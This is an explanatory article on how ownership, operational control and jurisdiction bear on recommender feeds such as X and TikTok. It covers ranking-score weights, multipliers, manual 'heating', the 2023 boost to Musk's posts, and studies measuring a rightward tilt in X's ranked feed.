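# Does it matter who controls a recommender system? Ownership, jurisdiction and trust

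## What does it mean to control a recommender system?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts or videos each user of a platform sees. It builds the main feed on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter). TikTok has more than a billion users, about 170 million of them in the United States. Governments have begun to ask who owns the companies that run these systems, and which states can give those companies orders.

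Two changes of ownership have made the question practical. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and a joint venture with new majority owners took over TikTok's US service in January 2026. The TikTok deal was a response to the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of 2024 (the "divestiture law"), under which TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, had to give up the app in the United States or face a ban. The law is based on the assumption that control of a feed matters, but "control" covers several powers, which different people may hold.

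### How a feed is made

X is the best-documented case, because the company has published much of its code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version from the finished feed back to the parts that produce it. The system first gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and others selected using models of the user's interests. Fixed rules then remove posts that are older than 48 hours or that the user has already seen. A machine-learning model estimates how the user will react to each remaining post. In the documentation that X (2026) published with a later version, the model predicts 15 actions, including liking, replying, reposting, blocking the author and reporting the post.

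A formula turns those predictions into one number, the ranking score, which decides the post's place in the feed:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that the user takes one particular action, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. Unwelcome actions, such as blocking, carry negative weights and push a post down. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts, from the weights, which are the platform's own judgement of how much each reaction is worth. In the 2023 version, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5.

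Some invented numbers show how much hangs on that judgement. Suppose the model gives a holiday photograph a 20 per cent chance of a like, 2 per cent of a repost and 1 per cent of a reply. With the 2023 weights it scores 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.135, or 0.255. A quarrelsome post with chances of 5, 1 and 4 per cent scores 0.025 + 0.01 + 0.54, or 0.575, and goes above the photograph. Now lower the reply weight and leave everything else alone. Somewhere around 2.8 the photograph overtakes the quarrel, although the forecasts about the user have not changed at all. (X did cut the reply weight, to 5.0, in the weights it published in August 2026. That would not be enough to reverse this pair.)

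The score does not fully determine what a viewer sees. By default, X's 2025 code multiplies it by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply. Further filters, if the company switches them on, remove posts with labels such as spam or gore. The system then adds advertisements.

TikTok works in much the same order. The US appeals court that upheld the divestiture law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (D.C. Circuit, 2024) described a pool of candidate videos that models score and rank by likely appeal. Staff can also promote chosen videos ("heating") or limit them ("filtering") to serve the company's commercial or other goals. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that TikTok's feed responds both to deliberate signals, such as marking a video "Not Interested", and to behaviour as slight as skipping one.

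### Ownership, operational control and jurisdiction

Ownership means holding shares or voting rights in the company that runs the platform, and a controlling stake is large enough to decide the company's policy. Operational control is the practical ability to change the code, the trained model, the moderation rules or who can access the data, whoever holds the shares. Jurisdiction is the reach of a state's law over a company, its staff or its data.

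Imagine a video app called Lantern. A Norwegian family owns 70 per cent of the voting shares through a company in Oslo. The family has no engineers, so it pays a firm in Brazil, whose staff write the ranking code and hold the passwords. Lantern has its registered office and servers in Canada. Only the contractor's staff can immediately remove a video from people's feeds. The family could order them to do it and dismiss the contractor for refusing, but it could not make the change itself, and it might never notice if the contractor made one unasked. A Canadian court could order Lantern to hand over users' location records even if the family objected.

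Jurisdiction is the messiest of these powers because several states can hold it at once. Canadian law applies to Lantern's servers, Brazilian law to the engineers and Norwegian law to the family. Lantern's home state, meaning the state where the company that controls the platform is based, is Norway, but none of its code or user records are there. If the family sold its shares to a Korean firm, the engineers in Brazil would still have the passwords the next day.

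Before its sale, TikTok's ownership and operation were spread across several countries. Its ultimate parent, ByteDance Ltd., is a Cayman Islands company whose Chinese founder, Zhang Yiming, kept a 21 per cent stake. A Californian subsidiary provided the app to Americans. The American version ran in a cloud operated by the US company Oracle, and TikTok said that a separate US subsidiary approved every decision to promote or demote a video on it. But engineers in China still helped develop the recommender system. The U.S. Supreme Court also noted in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) that Chinese law requires ByteDance to "assist or cooperate" with the state's intelligence work.

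TikTok's lawyer, Andrew Pincus, told the appeals judges that the company's American arm was "not owned by China" but by a Cayman holding company, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He was right about the shares, but Chief Judge Srinivasan had just raised a worry about what China might do to the American arm, and a state can do a good deal through law alone. CBS News reported that the Chinese government vowed to block any sale of TikTok's algorithm.

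The divestiture law distinguishes between some of these powers. A sale satisfies the law only if foreign adversary control ends and the new business has no "operational relationship" with the old owner over the algorithm or the data. Investors in rival companies allege in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) that the 2026 deal left such a relationship in place.

### Two risks that need different evidence

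Most of the worry about who controls a feed concerns two risks. The first is covert content manipulation, or secretly promoting or suppressing material for the political ends of the operator or a state. The second is state access to user data, where a government obtains records the platform keeps, such as what somebody watched and where their phone was. The TikTok litigation involved both risks, which are easy to confuse but leave different kinds of evidence.

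Manipulation changes what the feed shows, so researchers can look for it with audits, which test a recommender system from the outside. They may run sock-puppet accounts, which imitate users and record what the feed shows them, or collect data that real users donate. The results are hard to interpret because researchers need to know how often a topic would appear without manipulation. A topic may be scarce on a platform because someone suppressed it, because few people post about it, or because that platform's users tend to skip it. Even a clear gap does not establish a motive, so proving manipulation usually also requires evidence from inside the company, such as an instruction, a changed setting or a witness.

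Published code gives outsiders only a partial view of a recommender system. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which X's 2025 release depended on models, labels or settings that the company had left out. X has since filled one of those gaps by publishing its weights, but outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the code it published.

Access to users' data doesn't show in the feed, since even an impartial feed could run on servers that an intelligence service copies every night. The evidence has to come from access logs, staff permissions, the location of servers, and laws that compel disclosure. The law firm Alston & Bird lists evidence of this kind in its summary of what the appeals court accepted, including that TikTok had failed to stop employees in China from using IP addresses and other data to track particular US citizens.

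Manipulating a feed requires operational control for as long as the manipulation lasts. Obtaining user records requires access only long enough to copy them, and selling the platform later does not retrieve the copy.

The Supreme Court upheld the divestiture law because of the data risk, without relying on the risk of covert manipulation. The Daily Signal reported that Justice Neil Gorsuch praised his colleagues for declining to endorse the government's interest in preventing such manipulation.

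### Does the owner matter at all?

Some researchers argue that feeds designed to maximize engagement work much the same way whoever owns them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that the "similarities between different platforms' recommendation algorithms overwhelm their differences". He explains that a company may care about revenue or civic health, but to decide which post to show a given person next, its software needs signals that every post yields immediately, such as likes, replies and watch time. Edelson, in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, likewise traces the design of feeds to companies' business models, which a new owner from another country would not necessarily change.

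Twitter's history gives this engagement view some support. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes the system before Musk's takeover, which used models that predicted likes, retweets and replies, with further rules on top. X's 2026 documentation still describes a weighted sum of predicted reactions. When Li and Gao applied X's 2026 weights in their simulation of the 2023 system, the order of posts hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.995 with the old order). That was only one fairly mild change of weights, though, and more extreme settings in the same simulation produced a substantially different ranking.

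The buyer of a platform also inherits its users, whose data shapes what the algorithm recommends. Narayanan argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. He also doubts that engineers have much control over the effects of what they build. His example is Facebook, which changed its formula in 2018 to favour friends and family and found that divisive posts gained reach instead.

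The ownership view is concerned with what somebody could do with the same machinery. Platforms optimise for engagement out of commercial habit, and an owner with other interests can stop doing so for one subject in one week while the rest of the feed carries on as before. This can happen even if feeds are similar on average. A simplified simulation in Narayanan's own essay gives this view some support. Cutting the chance that users see a post by 10 per cent barely changed its reach, while a 20 per cent cut reduced its reach tenfold. The author of such a post would find it hard to tell the demotion from bad luck.

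The home state can also influence a recommender system by pressuring the people who run it, even if it has no interest in running a video app itself. The US government told the appeals court that TikTok "would try to comply if the PRC [People's Republic of China] asked" for changes to what Americans saw. TikTok and ByteDance called the government's concerns speculative. An argument from capability is always open to that reply, because it can be sound even if nobody has yet used the capability. The engagement view is also incomplete, because it concerns what people see and barely covers who can read their records.

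Both positions can answer the same question: what would differ if the software and users started out the same and only the owner or the legal home changed? If a new owner replaced Lantern's Norwegian family, every feed would be identical on the first morning. Any difference would come later, through somebody's decision. For example, the new owner might want a friend's videos promoted, and the engineers in Brazil might comply. That still counts as an effect of the owner, because the test holds only the starting point fixed. If the family stayed but Lantern's registration and servers moved from Canada to a state whose police can demand records without a judge, the feeds would again be identical, but the police could immediately get records that were out of their reach the day before.

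Nobody can run this experiment on a real platform, because no platform has an identical copy with a different owner. Kaplan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on individual accounts. They replayed one TikTok account's viewing history to make clones, checked that the feed treated the clones alike, and then had the clones behave differently, so that they could attribute any divergence to the behaviour.

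Researchers are left comparing a feed before and after a sale, but over the same period staff and users leave and the news changes. Some of what follows a sale would have happened under any owner. Twitter might well have built a language model into its ranking system without Musk, as X did with Grok, the model from his own AI company. Mark Zuckerberg told investors on the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that Meta was merging language models with the recommender systems behind Facebook and Instagram.

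## How can an owner change what a feed shows?

To change a feed after a sale, someone has to adjust the weights in the ranking score, multiply some posts' scores, promote items by hand, rewrite the filters, retrain the model on other data, or replace the staff who do this work. Some of these changes take effect almost immediately, and the best records of nearly all of them are inside the company.

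### Weights and multipliers

Platforms change their weights so often that Twitter left them out of the code it published in 2023 and released them in a separate file. By the time Narayanan wrote about the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the company had revised that file once. In the 2025 version, Bekavac and Mayer found 30 weights with a default of zero. The system loads their real values while it is running, and these can differ between groups of users. An engineer with permission to edit the settings can therefore change the feed for everyone, or for one user in ten, without releasing new code, and the change is recorded in the company's own settings history.

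Outsiders can now follow some of the changes to X's feed because X has published its weights since August 2026. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, a user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model, listed four changes by December to the penalty for a predicted "not interested". The penalty rose from 43.2 points to 55.72. A like was worth 0.708 points, so one expected "not interested" cancels about 79 expected likes.

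Weights are hard to aim at particular people because they apply to every post. Li and Gao simulated Twitter's 2023 system with 2,083 sets of weights, looking for any that would narrow the gap in exposure between posts linking to unreliable sites and those linking to reliable ones. About three-quarters of the sets widened the gap.

A multiplier is much easier to aim. As an illustration, take an invented platform where a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10, and two posts that are competing for the same user's attention:

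| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score | Score if B has a multiplier of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Post B | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 | 0.20 |

Post A ranks above post B until someone doubles B's score, which puts B first. The user has done nothing differently, and the model's predictions about them are the same. An engineer could also put B first by cutting the reply weight from 10 to below 3.75, but that would change the ranking in every feed on the platform, while doubling B's score affects only that post.

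Any factor above 1.5 reverses the order of this pair. With a factor of 1,000, B would score 100. An ordinary post on this platform can score at most 11, and only if the user is certain to like it and reply to it, so B would come first whatever anyone else had posted.

Platforms routinely use multipliers. In 2023 Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying "Blue" subscribers by 4 for users who followed them and by 2 for users who did not. Narayanan warned that this did not necessarily mean two to four times the audience, because a post's reach depends on how users respond to it at each step. The real gain could be smaller or larger. Bekavac and Mayer found that these explicit boosts no longer run in the 2025 code. But the ranking model still receives each author's subscription status, and may have learned to favour or disfavour subscribers by an amount that nobody outside X can see directly.

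A multiplier can favour a person or subject only if there is a label for that person or subject. The code that Twitter released in 2023 contained flags for whether a user was a Democrat or a Republican, and for whether Elon Musk had written the tweet, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025). X's 2025 code can use Grok to label each post as left, right or neutral. A comment in the code describes the label as for metrics only, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that uses it for ranking. The label doesn't change the ranking by itself, but anyone who can edit the ranking code could use it to tilt the feed by party with a few more lines. The only sure evidence would be those lines or the setting that switches them on.

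### Promotion by hand

Staff can also bypass the forecasts and choose which videos to promote. TikTok employees call this "heating", and Emily Baker-White made it public in Forbes' *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (2023), drawing on internal documents and six current and former employees of TikTok and ByteDance. An employee enters the number of views a video should get, and the system keeps showing it until it reaches that number, according to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*. Staff often used heating to attract influencers and brands, offering to boost their videos in return for a partnership.

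According to the documents, heated videos made up one to two per cent of the videos people watched each day. TikTok replied that only a few US staff could heat videos, and that they did so to about 0.002 per cent of videos, according to TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral*. Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of views and the second a share of videos. If they are and cover the same feeds, an average heated video got 500 to 1,000 times as many views as an average video. TikTok's figure would then show how selective the staff were, but little about how much of people's viewing they chose.

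Heating needs no engineer and starts working as soon as someone enters a number. It should also be fairly easy for people with internal access to inspect, because each use is a separate act by an employee. At the time, TikTok was negotiating a security agreement with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the government body that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. Business Insider reported that under the proposed terms only vetted staff of TikTok's US Data Security subsidiary could heat videos in the United States, and that CFIUS and outside monitors could audit their use of it. Users could not inspect it themselves, and Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Forbes that disclosing where and how TikTok used heating "would be a first step".

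X may have a similar mechanism. An internal table lists "evergreen" posts, which can reach people's feeds through extra routes, including across national borders. Those routes are off by default in the 2025 code. Bekavac and Mayer could not find out what qualifies a post for the table, or whether a person or a program adds the posts.

### Filters and moderation rules

Moderation teams write the rules on what to remove or hold back, and engineers turn those rules into filters. A new rule can take effect as quickly as a new ranking weight. Users may not know the rule exists, because platforms increasingly leave borderline posts up and rank them lower without telling anyone.

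The published code may not reveal a change either. Bekavac and Mayer could read the filters for spam, gore and similar content in X's 2025 release, but they found no definitions of those labels because Grok assigns them outside the published code. If X rewrote its instructions to Grok so that "spam" covered more posts, the filter would remove more posts even though its own code stayed the same.

A label's name is a poor guide to what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Meta's AI agent Muse, which described certain web addresses as being on a "safety blocklist". The list included the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press.

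Outside researchers can see the results of rules like these but have to guess at the rules. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) found that Twitter posts with links to other sites got systematically less visibility, and that similar accounts could differ in visibility by orders of magnitude. It found no systematic penalty against particular communities. A rule against links would explain why posts with links were less visible, but so might an ordinary engagement model, if people who follow a link tend not to come back and press "like".

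X recently added an "Under the Hood" page where people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file of any labels on their account or posts, according to a TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The fuller code release is still incomplete. Mick found a new label for posts that fish for replies, which removes the points those replies would earn them, but he could not confirm that it was working because the last switch was missing from the public code.

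### Training data and staff

An owner could also change the feed by changing the data the model learns from. Suppose a platform leaves a month of reactions to posts about a rail strike out of the training data. With less evidence that people care about the strike, the next version of the model will probably predict fewer likes and replies for such posts. The feed will then rank them lower, even though every weight, multiplier and filter is the same.

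Changing the training data is slow, because nothing happens until the company retrains the model, and imprecise, because engineers cannot be sure what the model will learn. It is also very hard to detect, because the evidence would be in the records of what went into the training set. In 2023 Twitter withheld both its models and their data, saying that they would expose users' private behaviour. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a model had been trained to underrate a subject or the public had lost interest in it.

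Training data can also prolong the effects of the other methods. If a platform boosts someone's posts for a week, users will like some of them, and the model will later learn from those likes. Some of the boost might then remain after an engineer removes the multiplier.

The one thing an owner can do without technical help is hire and dismiss people. This takes effect immediately and affects everything else, since the remaining staff set the weights, write the rules and choose the data. Dismissals are also the most visible change, because former employees talk. But those dismissed may include people who would have refused an order or told the public about it. Under Musk, Twitter dismissed the team that worked on making its algorithm more transparent.

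### Musk's posts in February 2023

One episode at Twitter involved several of these methods within about a day. On 12 February 2023, the night of the Super Bowl, Musk and President Biden both tweeted in support of the Philadelphia Eagles. Biden's tweet got nearly 29 million views and Musk's a little over 9 million. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which drew on company documents and interviews with people familiar with the events, Musk flew back to San Francisco that night to ask his staff why his tweet had got fewer views.

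About 80 people worked on the problem overnight after Musk's deputies told the engineers they would all lose their jobs if they did not fix it. Musk had recently fired one of the company's two remaining principal engineers, who had told him that his view counts were falling partly because people were less interested in him.

By Monday afternoon the engineers had multiplied the scores of Musk's tweets by 1,000. They also exempted his tweets from the filters and the rule that stops one account from flooding the feed. People who opened the app saw a dozen or more of his tweets and replies, whether or not they followed him.

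There was a good reason to investigate, because some engineers estimated that Musk's tweets were appearing only about half as often as they should have, based on their usual performance. That might justify repairing a fault, or even boosting his tweets by a factor of 2. But a factor of 1,000 works like the one in the invented example above, where no ordinary post could compete.

Musk called the report "bogus" and said Twitter would sue the "disgruntled employee" behind it, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’*. Two sets of measurements support Platformer's account. In *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*, Gravino and colleagues (2024) tracked the tweets of Musk and Biden from 1 to 21 February. They used the first seven days as a baseline and measured later tweets by z-score, the number of standard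 deviations above or below that week's average. Between 13 and 16 February, the views of Musk's tweets, averaged over seven tweets at a time, reached a z-score of about 4. If views were normally distributed, a score that high would almost never occur by chance. Biden's tweets showed no such jump.

The probability that a viewer would like each tweet did not rise, although Musk got more likes in total because more people were seeing his tweets. Normally, when a post does well, people like it at an unusually high rate and the system shows it more as a result. Here the views rose without a rise in the like rate, as one would expect if somebody had increased the exposure directly. The study's design is limited, with one comparison account and a one-week baseline, and press coverage of Musk's feed on some of those days could have led more people to look at it.

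Milli and colleagues used a method less exposed to that problem in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each account, they counted its tweets in the feeds Twitter's algorithm made for a group of users, and subtracted the number in the same users' chronological feeds. Musk's account gained more than any other, by a wide margin. Part of that gain could have come from the normal formula, which may favour a famous user who tweets constantly. Neither team could see the multiplier, but both found the effect it would have had, at around the time Platformer's sources say it was running.

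Musk openly joked about the boost on the Tuesday, with a picture of a woman labelled "Elon's tweets" force-feeding another, labelled "Twitter", from a bottle. Gravino and colleagues recorded a backlash under the hashtag #BlockElon. By then, the engineers had lowered the boost factor but not removed it.

### Why most owners hold back

Most owners have a commercial reason to leave the ranking alone. A platform earns money when people keep scrolling, and the ranking score estimates which posts will keep them scrolling. Every post that moves up for some other reason pushes down one that users would probably have preferred. Li and Gao's simulation shows how much a feed may have to change to serve another goal. The set of weights that most reduced the exposure of unreliable posts counted only quote-posts, which would have produced a very different feed. Among the sets that kept the order of posts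 close to the original, the best one reduced that exposure only about a third as much.

A company can favour some content for commercial reasons, as TikTok's staff did when they heated videos because it was good for business. The argument is only that a company seeking profit will avoid changes that drive users away, and it fails if the owner is willing to lose money on them. Musk had spent $44 billion on Twitter. Someone with a controlling stake in a private company has few other shareholders to answer to, and can accept a worse feed and lower revenue in return for attention, political influence or help for another business. Even so, users' complaints seem to have had some effect on Musk, who promised "adjustments" after the feed caused an uproar.

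The profit motive also stops protecting a feed when a state can punish the company. The state doesn't bear the cost of a duller feed. Suppose hiding a subject would cost an app $1 million a month in lost viewing, but refusing would get it banned from a market worth $50 million a month. A manager who cared only about profit would hide the subject.

A tilt may be too small for users to notice, in which case the owner loses almost no engagement. Li and Gao tested a rule, designed to limit misinformation, that lowers the score of any post unlikely to attract replies or quotes. At one setting, it cut unreliable posts' share of exposure by about 8 per cent, while 98.6 per cent of the posts in the top fifth of the ranking stayed there. Engagement fell little partly because the rule demoted posts that the model already expected to draw fewer replies. An owner who wanted to hold back a popular subject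 would have to give up more engagement. Still, the test suggests that a rule can shift a whole category of posts while leaving the top of the feed almost unchanged.

A very small tilt may not achieve much, however. In the example above, multiplying post B's score by 1.05 would raise it to 0.105, still well short of A's, and B would overtake only posts that were already almost level with it. The effect would add up only across a great many near-ties and a great many users. A platform the size of TikTok has enough of both, and it can also hide a much stronger push by using it rarely. If heated videos made up one to two per cent of views, an average user saw one heated video in every 50 to 100 they watched, with nothing to make it stand out.

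## What happened to Twitter's feed after Elon Musk bought the company?

Musk took over Twitter on 27 October 2022. Twitter remained a US company, and the remaining engineers kept running much the same ranking software. The sale therefore comes closer than any other to changing only a platform's owner, and it is also the one researchers have measured best.

Musk dismissed the top executives and then half of the workforce (Serlin and Yorgason, 2026, *Buying Followers*), and in November 2022 he let Donald Trump and several banned far-right figures return. The company dissolved its Trust and Safety Council, an advisory group. In 2023 it put more posts from strangers into the default feed, and more of Musk's own. Many liberal users left. Someone who found the feed more conservative in 2024 than in 2021 might have been noticing a change in ranking, in moderation, or in who was still posting.

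### The tilt before the sale

When Twitter introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016, it left a random 1 per cent of its users on the old chronological feed, which showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Ferenc Huszár and colleagues used that group to measure how ranking affected the reach of politicians' tweets. They compared how many users saw tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, with and without ranking, between April and August 2020. A score of 0 per cent meant that ranking did not change a party's reach, and 100 per cent meant that ranking doubled it.

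Ranking increased the reach of major parties on both the left and the right, but in six of the seven countries the largest mainstream right-wing party gained more than its left-wing rival. In Canada the Conservatives gained 167 per cent and the Liberals 43 per cent, and in Britain the Conservatives gained 176 per cent and Labour 112 per cent. In Germany, the seventh country, the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

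Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between an individual politician's party and the boost their tweets received. The right could still have an advantage at the party level, because politicians share readers. Suppose ranking brings 100 extra readers to each of two politicians in the same party. If these are the same 100 people, the party reaches 100 more people, but if they are all different, it reaches 200 more. The right's advantage may have come from less overlap among its politicians' readers rather than from larger boosts for individual politicians.

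The team could not establish the cause, though they cited research suggesting that parties use Twitter differently. A deliberate tilt seems unlikely, since Twitter's managers at the time banned Trump five months later.

The ranked feed still tilted slightly to the right in the first weeks after the sale. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, ran automated accounts from 2 to 25 November 2022, a period they treat as a baseline before Musk's main changes. The 18 accounts they analysed followed other users but never posted or liked anything. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average author in the ranked feed was 0.12 further right than in the chronological feed. Whom an account followed mattered far more. Authors in the feeds of accounts with right-leaning networks were 1.54 further right than those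 in the feeds of accounts with left-leaning networks.

### Accounts close to the owner

By February 2023 the ranked feed also favoured particular accounts, above all Musk's. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Alexandros Efstratiou and colleagues reanalysed the ranked and chronological feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected from 806 US users between 11 and 27 February. Most of the users leaned left, so the team matched the 188 who leaned right with 188 similar left-leaning users and counted how many of the 376 saw each account in each feed.

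Musk appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 users and the ranked feeds of 179. The multiplier on his posts that month probably accounts for part of the difference. The next largest gains went mostly to provocative commentators such as the Hodgetwins (39 more users) and Jack Posobiec (32 more). The satirical site The Onion appeared in 43 fewer users' ranked feeds than chronological feeds, the Associated Press in 40 fewer and the *New York Times* in 33 fewer.

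Right-leaning accounts gained exposure among Democrats, Republicans and Independents. Their share of Democrats' ranked feeds was about twice what would be expected from the accounts those users followed.

Efstratiou and colleagues then asked whether politics itself explained this. They used a regression on 2,667 accounts to estimate how much each feature of an account contributed to its gain or loss, with the others held fixed. The features included follower numbers, verification, political leaning, the share of tweets that a language model judged to stir up conflict, and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted the account since buying the company.

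After controlling for all of these factors, leaning right made no difference to exposure. Musk's attention had the largest positive association with exposure, at about 1.5 extra users out of the 376, and posting tweets that stirred up conflict was also associated with more exposure. Right-leaning accounts had more of both. About 30 per cent of their tweets stirred up conflict, against 22 per cent for left-leaning accounts, and Musk had interacted with 99 of them, compared with about 48 if he had spread his attention evenly. Left-leaning accounts still lost exposure relative to neutral ones after the same controls.

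This result could arise without a rule favouring the right, but that only partly clears Musk. An engagement formula would reward conflict-stirring posts under any owner. However, if right-leaning accounts gained because Musk kept replying to them from the most visible account on the platform, then controlling for his replies removes part of the owner's effect from the estimate.

The regression cannot prove that Musk's attention caused the gains. He may have replied to accounts that were already growing, and Efstratiou and colleagues call their findings "not necessarily causal". A celebrity with his following could also have boosted other accounts without owning the company, but could not have had engineers multiply the scores of his own posts.

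Subscribing to Twitter Blue seems to have had much less effect. In the regression, subscribers' accounts got no more exposure than unverified ones, although the code Twitter published a month later boosted subscribers' scores.

### Seven weeks with the algorithm on or off

None of this shows whether the ranked feed changed anyone's mind. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports a field experiment that tested this in the summer of 2023. X offered two feeds, the ranked "For You" and the chronological "Following", so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help. They recruited US adults who used X at least several times a month through the polling firm YouGov. They surveyed the participants, randomly assigned each one to a feed, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed them again. In total,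 4,965 people finished.

Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used the ranked feed, which is the default, and 24 per cent used the chronological one. Some people were therefore turning the algorithm on and others were turning it off. The researchers analysed these two groups separately, comparing people who switched with those who had started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Change after seven weeks, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
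|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of President Zelensky of Ukraine | +7.4 | −0.8 |

Only the changes in the "on" column are statistically significant. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If views followed a bell curve, that would move the average person from the 50th to about the 55th percentile.

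The estimated effect on partisanship and affective polarization (how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other) was close to zero, at −0.004 standard deviations. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) describes a shift "in a pro-Republican direction", which is accurate for people's views on issues but could mislead readers about party loyalty. Judith Möller, a communication researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, called the effects small. In her view, the study shows that media content affects how people judge issues, but does not show that it can fundamentally change their political attitudes.

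Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their ranked and chronological feeds. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3 per cent more common. Posts from political activists were 27 per cent more common, and posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less common. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average.

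### Why switching the algorithm off did nothing

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. Participants who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds held 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. A user who switches the algorithm off after years still follows the accounts it introduced, and so keeps seeing much of the same material.

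The asymmetry may instead reflect who started on the chronological feed. These people had deliberately chosen it, and they were older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. The researchers adjusted for these differences and the asymmetry remained, but they could not adjust for temperament. Someone who insists on controlling their own feed may also react differently to losing that control. The "on" result is also based on 1,206 people, about a quarter of the sample, and the effect seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats hardly changed.

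The asymmetry helps explain an older result. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. The users saw a different mix of political content and engaged less, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarization. Related experiments in 2020 reduced content from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts, and also had little or no effect on opinions.

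Meta's feed experiment tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off, on people who had used it for years. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect from switching it off. The Meta result is therefore compatible with an effect from switching the algorithm on, but it does not show that Facebook's algorithm had one. Showing that would take an experiment on people who had not yet used it.

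Meta was also running temporary election measures at the time. Bagchi and colleagues, in a critique cited by Duskin and colleagues, argue that these measures may explain why the ranked feed showed less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological one.

Serlin and Yorgason raise an objection that is more relevant to ownership. The Meta experiments altered one component of the feed at a time, and none tested what would happen if an owner used the platform to persuade users of his own views. Some evidence suggests that deliberate changes to a feed can influence users. In an experiment that Gauthier and colleagues cite, researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility up or down in people's X feeds, and this changed how polarized their feelings were.

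### The algorithm's effect is not the owner's effect

The *Nature* experiment compares X with and without ranking, both under Musk's ownership, so it does not show how much of the effect came from him. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that ranking already favoured the right under the previous owners. Nobody ran the same experiment before and after the sale, which would have been needed to isolate the owner's contribution.

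The next best evidence is a series of comparisons between the ranked feed and the chronological one, each made at a particular time. For the latest, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 sock-puppet accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. A language model operated each account according to one of 14 invented personas, deciding which posts to like and whom to follow.

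| Study | Period | What ranking did for the right | What ranking did for the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | April–August 2020, before the sale | British Conservatives' reach +176% | Labour's reach +112% |
| Duskin and colleagues | November 2022, just after the sale | Average author 0.12 further right on a scale of −1 to +1 | (same measure) |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Summer 2023 | Conservative posts +20% | Liberal posts +3% |
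| Morosini and colleagues | November 2024 | Right-leaning posts +23% | Left-leaning posts −6%, not statistically significant |

The measures in the table differ too much to conclude from the last column that the left lost its boost under Musk. Huszár and colleagues measured reach, which can grow for every party at once, because ranking can show popular tweets to far more people than would otherwise see them. The two later studies measured shares of the feed, where one kind of post can gain only if another loses. The summer 2023 and late 2024 rows are the most comparable, and they show roughly the same advantage for the right even though Musk publicly endorsed Trump in between.

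The firmest finding is that the feed tilts to the right. Morosini and colleagues found this tilt in the feeds of left-leaning personas (right-leaning posts +22 per cent) as well as right-leaning ones (+25 per cent), so it is not just the result of showing users what they agree with. Gauthier and colleagues also found it among both Democrats and Republicans.

The formula could produce such a tilt without anyone intending it. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025), which followed two test accounts for four weeks, suggests that the feed favours engaging posts and that members of the AfD and BSW parties may attract more likes and reposts than those of the larger parties.

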